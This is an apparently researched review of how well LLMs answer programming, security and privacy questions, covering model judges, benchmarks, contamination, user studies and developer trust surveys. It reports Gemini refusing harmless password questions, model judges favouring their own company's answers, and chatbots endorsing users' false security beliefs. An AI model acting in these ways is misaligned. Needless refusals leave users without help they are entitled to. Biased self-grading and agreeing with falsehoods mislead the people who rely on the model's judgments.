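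Stronger models make better judges, but researchers keep finding tasks on which they fail. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight models judged whether 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct. GPT-4 Turbo did best but still often misjudged code. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) covers three kinds of software task and finds that model judges' scores range from nearly as good as a person's to unusable, depending on the task. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tested 26 models as judges on harder coding problems and found much lower accuracy than earlier tests had.

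A newer model does not remove the problem. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from existing research that verdicts on code still depend on which model is the judge, how the task is set up and how the instructions are worded. A good result for one judge on one task is therefore weak evidence about other judges or tasks, and anyone who uses a model judge needs to check its verdicts against human judgments on their own task.

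### StackEval

*StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024) uses 925 Stack Overflow questions posted between January 2018 and September 2023, covering 25 programming languages. Every question had an accepted answer with at least one upvote. The three researchers worked for Prosus, the company that owns Stack Overflow.

The judge, GPT-4 Turbo according to ProLLM's *StackUnseen* (2024), a leaderboard for part of the project, receives the question, the accepted answer and the answer under test. It reasons step by step and then gives a score:

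- 3: accurate, with detail that makes the answer more useful
- 2: accurate enough for the user to carry on without more help
- 1: partly correct, but the user would have to keep searching
- 0: wrong, irrelevant or misleading

A model's acceptance rate is the share of its answers that score 2 or 3. The instructions allow small inaccuracies that don't affect whether the answer can be used. An answer with one misused term could be accepted under these instructions, although Kabir and colleagues would have marked it incorrect.

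To test the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, human experts graded model answers to 136 of the questions. The judge agreed with them on whether an answer was acceptable 84.4% of the time. Agreement fell to 73.9% when the judge wasn't given the accepted answer, or to 78.3% when it also skipped step-by-step reasoning. The judge therefore depends heavily on the accepted answer, and may well misgrade other answers if the accepted one is wrong or is only one of several good solutions.

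The 84.4% agreement is not corrected for chance. If the experts and the judge had each accepted 70% of the answers, for instance, kappa, which makes that correction, would be about 0.63. The published margin of 1.8 points is also too narrow, because it covers only the variation between ten runs on the same 136 answers. A different set of 136 answers could easily move the result by six points either way.

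Shah and colleagues also tested whether judges favor their own answers. None of the six models showed a statistically significant bias when it could see the accepted answer, but two did when it could not. This is reassuring about the main results, though it doesn't prove that the judges were unbiased.

The results below are from late 2024. The last two columns concern a set of newer questions, discussed next.

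| Model | StackEval (2018–2023) | StackUnseen (2024) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.5% | 83.0% | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 76.3% | 13.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.0% | 61.3% | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 55.7% | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 | 74.2% | 42.3% | 31.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.4% | 22.2% | 32.2 |

GPT-3.5's score of 54% on the older questions is close to what human graders found in 2023, though the grading rules differ enough that the similarity could be partly luck. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, had more than 95% of its answers accepted. This is strong evidence of progress because the same judge scored both models on the same questions.

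The judge's errors become a problem for the highest-scoring models. o1-preview failed on only about 42 of the 925 questions, but the judge disagrees with experts on roughly one answer in six, so its verdicts can't reliably show which of those failures were real or how many bad answers it passed. Shah and colleagues had also checked the judge on answers from weaker models, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot.

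StackEval has no human score to set beside these because, as in Hasan and colleagues' study, the accepted answer is the marking key.

### Questions a model may have seen before

StackEval's questions and accepted answers were public before most of these models existed, so a model may have memorised the answers that the judge uses to mark it. Researchers call this contamination. It affects similarity scores at least as badly, because a model that reproduces the accepted answer scores close to 1.

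Reis and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1 suggest that models memorise parts of Stack Overflow. A remembered answer is as good as a reasoned one for a programmer with an old and common question, so contaminated scores have some value, but they are a poor guide to how the model will do on a question nobody has asked before.

StackUnseen, the companion to StackEval, uses newer questions for this reason. The first release had 300 questions from October 2023 to March 2024, according to ProLLM's *Coding Assistant* (2024), and the second had 194 from March to May 2024. The scores in the table above seem to come from the second set alone, because the published percentages match whole numbers of questions out of 194 but not out of 300 or 494. With only 194 questions, chance could move a score by up to seven points either way.

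In the table, every model scored between 12 and 32 points lower on the newer questions. Contamination cannot explain the whole drop, because some new questions are about software that changed after the models' training data ended. One person could not find a file that older guides to the web framework Angular told them to edit, because version 17 had removed it. A model would struggle with that question even if it had not memorised answers to the older ones. By 2024, many programmers were also trying ChatGPT first, so the questions that still reached Stack Overflow were probably harder for models than those from 2018.

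Shah and colleagues conclude that stronger models cope better with unfamiliar questions, since their scores fell by fewer points. That conclusion depends on measuring the drop in points rather than the relative rise in failures. o1-preview's failure rate rose from 4.5% to 17%, nearly four times as high, while GPT-3.5's rose from 45.6% to 77.8%, or 1.7 times as high. o1-preview was clearly the best model on both sets, but it is much less clear whether it was also the least affected by the change.

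*How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) compared the software libraries that several models recommended for StackEval questions with those they recommended for 71 Python questions from StackUnseen. The two sets of libraries were about equally popular and well maintained. This suggests that the models' choice of libraries does not depend on having seen the question, but it has little bearing on whether the answers were right.

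New questions also become less useful for testing over time. A model trained in 2025 or 2026 may have been trained on everything in StackUnseen, and one that can search the web can find the accepted answer during the test. Shah and colleagues planned to add new questions twice a year, but ProLLM's leaderboard lists its last update as 14 November 2024, and there appear to be no published StackUnseen scores for models from 2025 or 2026. New questions are also getting scarce, because Stack Overflow now receives fewer than 1,000 a month.

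### InfiBench

Another defence against contamination is to reword old questions. Li, Geng and colleagues did this in *InfiBench* (2024), and also used no model judge. They started from Stack Overflow questions posted up to June 2023 that had an accepted answer, at least three answers with positive votes, and many views for their age. Five specialists chose 234 of these, covering 15 programming languages, and rewrote them as the short instructions people tend to type into a chat program.

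For each question, the specialist then wrote down how a program should mark the reply. The program looks for keywords in 57% of cases, runs the code against tests in 19%, checks how the model filled in the blanks in a template in 12%, and measures the overlap in wording with a reference answer in 12%. Some questions use more than one method. A reply can earn part of a point.

This took a lot of skilled work, but it seems to have been worthwhile. The marks agreed with human experts' 85.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% when GPT-4o did the marking. The scoring is also transparent, since anyone can read the rule used to mark an answer.

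The rules can still be so narrow that, as with cosine similarity, a correct answer fails because it uses a different method. One question asks how to style the direct children of an element with Tailwind CSS, a tool for designing web pages. The most popular human answer used a notation that arrived in version 3.1, and the marking rule checks for that notation. GPT-4 replied that Tailwind had no direct way to do this and suggested another method. The claim was out of date, but the answer got no marks even though its code would probably have worked.

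GPT-4 ranked first among more than 100 models with 70.6%, followed by GPT-4 Turbo with 68.4% and GPT-4o with 66.2%. GPT-3.5 scored 56.5%. These scores overstate the models' reliability because Li and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and counted only the best. A programmer who asks once may get a worse answer and not know it.

The original Stack Overflow answers, scored by the same rules, would get 65.2%. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that their rewording works, since a model that merely recited the old answers would not score highest. The result does not show that GPT-4 was more reliable than the people whose answers it beat, because they were answering the original questions and could not have known that a program would later check for a particular template or function name. They also got one attempt each. The figure is more useful as a measure of the scoring.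 If well-regarded human answers lose about a third of the marks, a model's missing 30% cannot all be errors.

StackEval and InfiBench also rank OpenAI's models differently. GPT-4 was slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo on InfiBench but 14 points behind it on StackEval. Chance could explain the gap on InfiBench, but is unlikely to explain the one on StackEval. StackEval's model judge may give more credit for a full explanation than InfiBench's keyword rules do, and the models were instructed to be brief on InfiBench questions that mainly called for prose. GPT-4 Turbo also graded its own answers on StackEval, though the test for favoritism found no significant effect. Small differences on either benchmark are a poor basis for choosing a model.

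Li and colleagues' leaderboard lists no model newer than mid-2024. Later models appear on other tests, such as *SWE-QA* (2025), which includes GPT-5.1 but asks about whole software projects rather than using Stack Overflow questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeAssistBench (CAB)* that InfiBench and StackEval both allow only a single exchange, with no access to the user's project. Real users can reply that a fix didn't work, but a model that would then have corrected it gets no credit on either benchmark. Researchers have become more interested in questions about whole projects partly because of these limitations.

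### Questions that nobody has answered

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange network, so that models could not have memorised accepted answers. They began with about three million questions and kept those that were at least two years old and had plenty of views and votes but no answers. Models then filtered the questions for clarity and difficulty, and human reviewers made the final choice. Most of the 500 are about science, especially mathematics, and only a small share come from Stack Overflow.

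StackEval includes only questions that people answered to the asker's satisfaction, while UQ includes only questions that nobody answered. A typical new Stack Overflow question lies somewhere between, so neither benchmark can show whether a person or a model would be more likely to answer it correctly. Some UQ questions may have gone unanswered for lack of attention rather than because they were hard, and a few may have solutions elsewhere on the web.

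Nie and colleagues had no accepted answers to mark against, so they used model judges to filter out bad answers before experts looked at the rest. Their main judge runs on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and works in three stages. It first infers a question from the answer and compares it with the real question, then checks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each stage three times and rejects the answer if any verdict is negative.

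They tested the judge on 500 answers to very hard exam questions with known solutions. It was right 82% of the time, close to the 84% for StackEval's judge. But the published figures imply that only about 13% of the answers were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 87% of the time. Of the answers the actual judge passed, 31% were correct (its precision), and it passed 34% of all the correct answers (its recall).

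This was still clearly better than simply asking a model whether an answer is correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when asked this, passed about 445 of the 500 answers, but only 13% of those were right, so it filtered out few of the wrong ones. Nie and colleagues also found that simple judges overrated answers from their own model or from others by the same company. The three-stage judge largely removed this bias. Shah and colleagues had found little favoritism on StackEval, but their judges could see an accepted answer, which probably helped reduce bias.

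The strongest model, o3-pro, passed the judge on 75 of the 500 questions (15%), Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 and GPT-4o on none. By 22 September 2025, experts, including some who had asked the original questions, had checked 91 of the 144 questions on which at least one model had passed. They found correct answers to ten of these questions, including one from Stack Overflow. Of the 46 o3-pro answers they checked, 4 were right. If its unchecked answers were right at the same rate, o3-pro solved six or seven of the 500 questions, a little over 1%.

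That estimate is probably somewhat low, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, and the experts finished checking more of the wrong ones. Still, the gap between 15% and roughly 1% is a reason for caution about any score that rests on a model judge alone, particularly for hard questions. Wrong answers often cited publications that don't exist, and the judge missed this because it could not look up references. The models tested are more than a year old, and current ones would presumably solve more of the questions.

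## What programmers notice, prefer and trust

Wrong answers accepted by a model judge inflate benchmark scores, but a programmer who accepts one may put the error into working software. Kabir and colleagues found errors in 52% of GPT-3.5's answers, then ran a small experiment to see whether programmers would notice them.

### How often programmers missed errors

The twelve participants, recruited by word of mouth, were seven graduate students, four undergraduates and one software engineer. All had at least three years' programming experience, and eight rated themselves as proficient. Four said they never used ChatGPT.

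The researchers drew eight questions at random from their graded sample. GPT-3.5 had answered five of them incorrectly. For each question, participants saw GPT-3.5's answer and the human answer in random order, in the same format and without labels. They rated both answers, chose the one they preferred and guessed which came from ChatGPT. They could run the code, search the web and read documentation, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT.

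Each person had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, which produced 56 pairs of ratings. They averaged a little over two minutes per answer, while the researchers had spent about 25 minutes grading each one.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Human answers | GPT-3.5 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

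The difference in comprehensiveness could be due to chance, but the other differences are statistically significant. On average, participants could tell that the human answers were more correct, but when judging individual answers, they failed to identify the wrong ones 39% of the time.

That figure comes from only five wrong answers, and a different five could have given a very different result. Under the one-error rule, some of the errors that participants overlooked may have been minor. Kabir and colleagues also don't report how often participants rejected a correct answer. Someone who called every answer wrong would have missed no errors, so the 39% alone doesn't measure how well people can tell good answers from bad ones.

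It is hard to say whether programmers do better or worse in ordinary work. The participants had little time and no project of their own to try the code in. But they were looking for errors and had a human answer to compare with ChatGPT's, and four of them said they used that comparison. Someone who asks only ChatGPT has no second answer and may not be looking for errors.

All twelve participants ran some of the code to check the answers, ten looked for flaws in the reasoning, and seven looked up terms they didn't know. They also correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, from its formal language, its length or errors that no person would make, but they evidently still missed mistakes in its answers.

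The risk to a programmer depends on how often a model is wrong and how often the error goes unnoticed. If 52% of GPT-3.5's answers are wrong and people miss the errors in 39% of those, about one answer in five would be both wrong and accepted (0.52 × 0.39 = 0.20). For a newer model with errors in 10% of its answers, the figure would be about 4% if people missed the same share. But they might miss more, because a stronger model's remaining errors could well be subtler.

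### Preferring a wrong answer

Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and GPT-3.5's 35% of the time. Of the GPT-3.5 answers they preferred, 77% were wrong.

The 77% figure is less alarming given that five of the eight GPT-3.5 answers (62.5%) were wrong. If participants had chosen between the two sources by tossing a coin, about 62.5% of the GPT-3.5 answers they picked would have been wrong. The difference between 62.5% and 77% could easily be chance, since participants preferred GPT-3.5's answer only about 20 times.

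The programmers still didn't choose well. The published percentages imply that they preferred GPT-3.5's answer in roughly 43% of the pairs in which it was wrong and 21% of those in which it was right. If they had mostly preferred it when it was right, well under 62.5% of the GPT-3.5 answers they preferred would have been wrong.

These two estimates assume that participants rated all eight questions equally often, which may not be true. Participants could skip unfamiliar questions, and few can have finished all eight. Kabir and colleagues say they shuffled the two answers to each question, but do not mention shuffling the questions. If most people started with the same four or five questions, the share of wrong answers they saw could have been quite different from five in eight. The percentages for missed errors and preferences are also hard to check, because they do not correspond to whole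 numbers of the 56 pairs. The researchers may have averaged them across participants.

Ten of the twelve participants mentioned correctness when asked what they based their preferences on. Six mentioned the language, of whom four liked ChatGPT's polite, structured style and two preferred the casual tone of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". Five mentioned the format or look of an answer, even though the researchers had given both answers the same formatting.

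Xu and colleagues' raters favored GPT-3.5 much less often (11%), but they could also call a tie, whereas participants here had to choose.

### Why wrong answers were convincing

In interviews after the test, Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors. Seven pointed to ChatGPT's logical-sounding explanations and its thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between missing errors and being unfamiliar with the topic, but they had so few ratings that they could have detected only a strong link. People are not always good at explaining their own mistakes, especially once they know they made them.

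A separate analysis of 2,000 more questions gives some idea of how the answers differed in style. The researchers used LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as emotion or certainty, on GPT-3.5's answer and the human answer to each question. They then calculated the relative difference:

(GPT-3.5's average frequency − human average frequency) / human average frequency

If people used hedging words ten times per thousand words and GPT-3.5 used them nine times, for instance, the difference would be −10%.

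| Kind of word | Example | GPT-3.5 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "because" | +24% |
| Certainty | "always" | −4% (could be chance) |
| Tentativeness | "perhaps" | −10% |
| Discrepancy | "should", "would" | −36% |
| Negative emotion | "hurt" | −34% |
| Fillers | "you know" | −83% |

GPT-3.5 also scored 13% higher on "clout", LIWC's measure of confident and influential language. It seems to have sounded confident more by leaving out doubts than by claiming certainty, since it used words like "always" no more often than people did. Leaving out doubts could make weak points harder for readers to find, because a person who writes "I guess" in the middle of an answer shows them which part to check. GPT-3.5's more frequent use of causal words also fits what participants said about its logical-sounding explanations.

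Kabir and colleagues also compared the tone of the answers, using a language model trained to classify the sentiment of Stack Overflow posts. It classed 85% of GPT-3.5's answers as positive, compared with 73% of the human ones. It classed only 2 of GPT-3.5's 2,000 answers and 21 of the human ones as negative.

Style is a plausible reason why people missed errors, but this analysis can't establish that because it compares GPT-3.5's answers with human ones. It would be more useful to compare the errors people missed with those they caught. A better test would be to give readers confident and hesitant versions of the same wrong answer.

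### Programming with one source or the other

Programmers usually want a program that runs, so judging an answer is only part of their work. In *ChatGPT vs. Stack Overflow*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) gave 44 students a programming task and let each use only ChatGPT or only Stack Overflow. The researchers describe ChatGPT as a version of GPT-3 tuned for conversation, so the students probably used the free version available at the time.

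Each student had an hour to do one of six tasks. The researchers used a questionnaire about courses and experience to put students of similar ability on the same task, then split them at random into 23 ChatGPT users and 21 Stack Overflow users. Most of the scores, out of 100, depended on how many tests the finished program passed.

| Task | Scores with ChatGPT | Average | Scores with Stack Overflow | Average |
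|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: find the longest text shared by two strings | 0, 80, 80, 100, 100 | 72 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm: find the longest rising and non-rising sequences in a list | 2, 2, 5, 20, 50 | 16 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm: count the prime numbers up to a very large limit | 5, 40, 40 | 28 | 5, 5, 35 | 15 |
| Library: extract text from images | 10, 78, 81 | 56 | 0, 0, 82 | 27 |
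| Debugging: repair a program that finds the largest rectangle in a chart | 0, 90, 90, 100 | 70 | 90, 90, 90 | 90 |
| Debugging: repair a program that predicts the quality of wine | 45, 60, 80 | 62 | 55, 80, 100 | 78 |

ChatGPT's advantage on the first two algorithm tasks is convincing despite the small groups. All nine Stack Overflow users scored zero, while nine of the ten ChatGPT users scored above zero. Across all six tasks, every ChatGPT user produced a program that ran, but six of the 21 Stack Overflow users did not.

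The other differences are much less certain. On the library task, a Stack Overflow user got the highest score, and the averages differ mainly because the other two in that group scored zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that Stack Overflow is better for debugging, but on the first debugging task one ChatGPT user's zero accounts for the whole gap. The other three ChatGPT users averaged 93, slightly more than the Stack Overflow group. The second debugging task had three students in each group, and ordinary differences in skill could explain the result.

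ChatGPT users were also faster to get a program running on the algorithm tasks. On the first, they averaged 22 minutes, against 51 for the Stack Overflow users (counting anyone who never managed it as 60 minutes). The averages were about 25 and 55 minutes on the second task, and 16 and 31 on the third. The researchers saw no clear difference in speed on the library and debugging tasks.

ChatGPT users took longer than Stack Overflow users to get from a program that ran to one that passed its first test. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that ChatGPT's code needed more repair. It may well have, but some Stack Overflow users first got their program running in the last two minutes of the hour, so they had no time for a long repair. Students' hand-in times are no better as a measure of speed. On the prime-number task, Stack Overflow users finished about ten minutes earlier on average, but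 only because one of them stopped after 25 minutes, and nobody in that group scored above 35.

Afterwards, students rated the helpfulness of their source from 1 to 5. ChatGPT averaged 4.0 and Stack Overflow 2.5. The most common complaint about ChatGPT was that its answers were wrong or out of date, so users could evidently notice errors and still find it very helpful. The most common complaint about Stack Overflow was that it lacked answers to their particular problem.

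These results show how well each source helped with a task, but they are weak evidence of whether an individual answer is right. Within an hour, a student could search existing posts but could hardly count on a reply to a new question. ChatGPT could also write a whole program on request, while a Stack Overflow user had to find and combine suitable pieces. Less accurate answers may still help more if they address the exact problem and the user can test the code. The tasks also suited ChatGPT because they came with precise instructions and clear tests, which many real questions lack.

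### What developers say about trust

Stack Overflow has asked about AI in its annual Developer Survey since 2023. The *2024 Developer Survey* asked respondents how much they trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools as part of their development workflow. They could choose from five answers, from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", with a neutral one in the middle.

TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* reports that 3% of respondents highly trusted the accuracy of AI tools in 2023 and 39% somewhat trusted it. Another 27% distrusted it (Wright, 2023, *Developers*). Little changed in 2024. But in 2025 trust fell to 33% and distrust rose to 46%, according to the survey's results page (cited in Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). Use of the tools meanwhile kept growing (Stack Overflow, 2026, *A look back before we look forward*).

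| Share of respondents | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% |
| Have a favorable view of them | 77% | 72% | 60% |
| Highly or somewhat trust their accuracy | 42% | 43% | 33% |
| Highly or somewhat distrust it | 27% | 30% | 46% |

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives a lower figure for trust in 2025, 29%, down from 40%. The company probably left out the people who "highly trust" AI in both years. Those who "somewhat trust" it made up 40% in 2024 and about 30% in 2025, when 33% trusted AI overall and 3% trusted it highly.

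Trust fell while the models became much more accurate, at least on benchmarks such as StackEval. One possible reason is that the users changed. People who started using AI in 2023 were presumably more enthusiastic about it than those who started in 2025, some of whom may have had little choice at work. Programmers may also have moved on to harder tasks, where the tools fail more often. If either explanation is right, the fall in trust is not evidence that the answers got worse.

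### The 2026 survey

Stack Overflow changed the question in its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) to "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents", followed by "as part of your workflow?" The new version no longer uses the word "accuracy" or the old answer options. The 14,304 respondents answered as follows.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
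| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that trust in AI rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, but the two years are not comparable. The 87% combines the four answers that include some trust. It therefore includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, who might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. The 2026 question also no longer has a neutral answer, and the 31% matches neither of the figures published in 2025. In 2026, 23% of respondents trusted AI for many tasks, and 7% trusted it for important decisions as well.

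Trust may still have risen. The share of respondents with a favorable view of AI tools was 62%, up slightly from 60% in 2025, and 80% used AI for at least an hour a day. But we can't tell from these two questions how much trust changed, if at all.

Nearly half chose the answer about output they can easily verify. That is sensible with a tool that makes mistakes, but it only works if people are good at verifying. Participants in Kabir and colleagues' experiment ran code and looked things up, but still missed many of the errors. Ten of the twelve stressed the need to check ChatGPT's answers, and some wanted links to official documentation. In 2026, 93% of Stack Overflow's respondents said it was at least somewhat important for an AI's answer to cite its sources.

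### Reading a survey by an interested company

Stack Overflow sells its archive to AI developers and promotes it as knowledge that people have checked, so it has a commercial interest in how developers see AI. This interest is more likely to affect which survey questions the company asks and which results it headlines than to alter the numbers. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the company publishes each respondent's answers, without names, so others can redo the calculations.

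Stack Overflow's 2025 survey asked users why they might still ask another person for help in a future where AI could do most coding. In a blog post, the company reported that 75% would do so when they don't trust the AI's answer, which even someone who nearly always trusts AI could agree with. The company's press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), can mislead readers because it describes the same result as three quarters of users who "don't trust AI answers".

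The survey's sample is probably a bigger problem. The company promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and people choose whether to take part. Programmers who stopped visiting Stack Overflow because ChatGPT answers their questions are less likely to see the invitation, which would make trust in AI look lower than it is among all programmers. The number of responses also fell from about 90,000 in 2023 to 30,903 in 2026, and fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the trust question. If the people who dropped out differ from those who stayed, part of any trend could come from the change in respondents.

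The overall figure also depends on which countries the respondents come from. Among the ten countries with the most respondents in 2025, trust ranged from 22% in Germany to 56% in India. With a larger share of respondents from India, the overall figure could have been considerably higher even if trust within each country were the same.

With so many responses, chance is not a serious concern, and AI use grew too much from 2023 to 2025 for these problems to explain the increase. The trust figures are good evidence of what Stack Overflow's own audience thought when it answered the same question in successive years. They are weak evidence about programmers in general, and they don't show how often AI answers are right, because respondents did not grade any answers. The trust question also doesn't cover human answers.

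A 2025 Google survey of software professionals gives a partial check on Stack Overflow's results, since Google sells AI tools and has a different interest. According to Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), 4% had a great deal of trust in AI and another 20% had a lot, while 23% trusted it a little and 7% not at all. The answer scales are too different for a close comparison with Stack Overflow's 33% and 46%. But few respondents chose the highest level of trust in either survey (4% in Google's and 3% in Stack Overflow's), even though more than 80% of Google's respondents said that AI had made them more productive.

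## Security and privacy advice in the answers

Nearly half of the developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Security advice is hard to verify because insecure code usually runs as well as secure code, and the fault may not show until somebody attacks the program. A programmer who isn't a security expert therefore depends heavily on the answer.

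An answer can help with security or privacy in three ways. It can address a direct question, such as how to store passwords. It can correct a false belief, such as that a website is trustworthy because its address begins with "https". Or it can warn about a danger the asker hasn't noticed, in reply to a question about something else. These tasks need separate tests because a model may correctly explain why passwords shouldn't be written into code, yet fail to point out a password in the code it is given.

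### Privacy questions from Stack Overflow

*Evaluating Privacy Questions From Stack Overflow* (Delile, Radel and colleagues, 2023) compared human answers with those of GPT-3.5. The researchers drew 270 questions at random from 932 posted between 2016 and 2023, and annotators with privacy expertise judged that 92 of them concerned privacy. Ten of those had no answer. For the other 82, the researchers took the accepted answer, or the most upvoted one if the asker had accepted none, and pasted the question unchanged into the free version of ChatGPT.

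Three annotators judged whether the two answers in each pair agreed. Any annotator who thought the answers disagreed then chose the more accurate one. The majority view decided each question.

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| The answers agreed | 46 (56%) |
| They disagreed, and Stack Overflow's was more accurate | 15 |
| They disagreed, and ChatGPT's was more accurate | 12 |
| They disagreed, with no majority for either | 9 |

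Stack Overflow's answer was equal or better on 61 questions (46 + 15, or 74%) and ChatGPT's on 58 (46 + 12, or 71%), a difference of three questions. If the two sources were equally good, the 27 decided disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 12 by chance about 70% of the time. The nine undecided questions could also have reversed the result. But with so few disagreements, Stack Overflow's true share of the wins could be anywhere from about 37% to 72%, so the study doesn't show that the sources were equally good.

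The 74% and 71% are not accuracy rates, although *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) quotes them as such. When two answers agreed, the annotators did not judge whether they were right, so both could have been wrong. The nine undecided questions count against both sources, even though one or both of the answers may have been fine.

The annotators' judgments were not very consistent, with a kappa of only 0.26 to 0.41. All three judged that the answers agreed in just 21 of the 46 pairs counted as agreeing. A different set of annotators could easily have judged more than three questions differently. The researchers hid the source of each answer, but annotators could probably often guess it because ChatGPT's answers averaged 289 words and the human ones 93.

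The questions may also have required little expertise in privacy. Delile and colleagues' examples include a missing PayPal setting and an iPhone app that failed to ask for permission to use the camera. Questions like these test knowledge of a particular programming tool more than privacy law. Before discussing their differences, one pair of annotators agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.12) on which questions were about privacy.

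This result looks much better for GPT-3.5 than that of Xu and colleagues, whose raters clearly favored the human answers. The study's rules probably explain part of the difference. Half of the 46 agreeing pairs were only "similar" matches, which could include alternative solutions, and the human answers did not need more than five upvotes to qualify. For programming questions that touch on personal data, GPT-3.5's answers may have been about as good as typical Stack Overflow answers in 2023, but the evidence is weak.

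### Security questions from ordinary users

Prakash, Lee and colleagues graded far more answers in *Assessment of LLM Responses to End-user Security Questions* (2024), but did not compare them with answers from Stack Overflow or any other forum. They collected 858 questions, mostly from the help pages of public agencies, security companies and other organisations, and added 42 rewordings. Typical questions were about how to recognise phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) or what to do about a hacked account.

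The study covers 1,244 responses, 900 from GPT-4 and 344 from Llama 3 and Gemini. Llama 3 and Gemini answered only questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly, so their responses show that they made the same kinds of error, but not how often they make them in general.

The researchers checked each answer against official sources and called it accurate only if everything in it was correct. Of GPT-4's answers, 73% were accurate, 68% included everything the user needed, 98% were relevant and 83% got to the point at once. Only 415 of the 900 answers (46%) met all four standards.

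GPT-4 did worst on how-to questions, where 31% of its answers contained an error and 43% left out something important. It often described menus that didn't exist or steps for the wrong device. It also did worse on questions that named a product or company. Its answers to those were accurate, thorough and relevant 44% of the time, compared with 60% for other questions. Users who follow wrong instructions will notice that a button is missing, but errors of principle are harder to spot, such as the claim that a VPN, which encrypts a user's internet connection, protects against phishing.

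GPT-4 also advised people to mix character types in their passwords and to change their passwords regularly. NIST, the US standards agency, no longer recommends either. Many websites still do, and many people on a forum presumably would too. Prakash and colleagues graded no human answers, so their study can't show whether a user would have got better advice from a person.

Gemini sometimes refused to answer. Its default safety settings blocked the question "Can a password be attacked by brute force?" (that is, by trying every combination). It also declined to give an example of a secure password, on the grounds that doing so would be a risk. Such refusals don't mislead users, but they leave harmless questions unanswered.

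### Correcting false beliefs

Someone who asks whether a claim is true may already half believe it, so a model that tends to agree with its users could do harm. Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* with 122 misconceptions they collected from research on public beliefs. They told GPT-3.5 and Bard, Google's chat program at the time, that they had heard each claim and asked whether it was true.

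One of the claims was "Websites that use HTTPS are trustworthy." HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and uses a certificate to confirm that the browser has reached the domain shown in the address bar. It does not show that the domain's owner is honest, and scammers can get certificates for their own sites.

Chen and colleagues asked about every misconception once, then four more times in the same words, and then in four different wordings. They added the first reply to each set of four, which gave two sets of five replies per misconception.

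| How they asked | GPT-3.5 rejected the claim | GPT-3.5 supported it | Bard rejected the claim | Bard supported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 70.5% | 16.4% | 72.1% | 26.2% |
| Five times, same wording | 58.2% | 27.0% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Five times, different wordings | 45.9% | 33.6% | 47.5% | 39.3% |

In the last two rows, a claim counts as rejected only if all five replies rejected it, and as supported if even one reply supported it. The remaining cases are mostly replies that took no clear position. Under this rule, the error rate can't fall as replies are added. A model with an independent 5% chance of supporting a claim each time would support it at least once in five tries 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23). The increase from the first row to the second therefore shows that some of the correct first replies were partly luck, not that repeating a question made the models less accurate.

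Comparing the second and third rows is fairer, because both use five replies. With different wordings, GPT-3.5 supported 41 misconceptions at least once, up from 33, and Bard supported 48, up from 37. The answer a user got apparently depended to some extent on how they phrased the question.

A serious weakness of the test is that every claim in it was false, so a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored 100%. When asked once, GPT-3.5 did worst on law, where it supported 6 of the 14 misconceptions, compared with 1 of 21 on malware and device security. The errors also differ in importance. One of the legal claims was that consent under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, must be "explicit". The law generally requires "unambiguous" consent, and requires explicit consent only in certain cases. A company's lawyer needs to know the difference, but most people could confuse the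 two words without harm.

Asking GPT-3.5 for its sources gave users little protection against wrong answers. Only 32% of the 946 web addresses it supplied were for pages that existed or had once existed. In a sample of the genuine links it gave for wrong answers, about 24% led to a page with the correct information. A user who followed one of those links could have discovered the mistake, but only by reading the page carefully.

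Some answers from GPT-4, a stronger model, still relied too much on HTTPS. Prakash and colleagues found 15 such responses across GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini. Llama 3, for instance, told a user worried about phishing that "https" and a lock icon showed that a site was secure and legitimate.

### Dangers the asker did not mention

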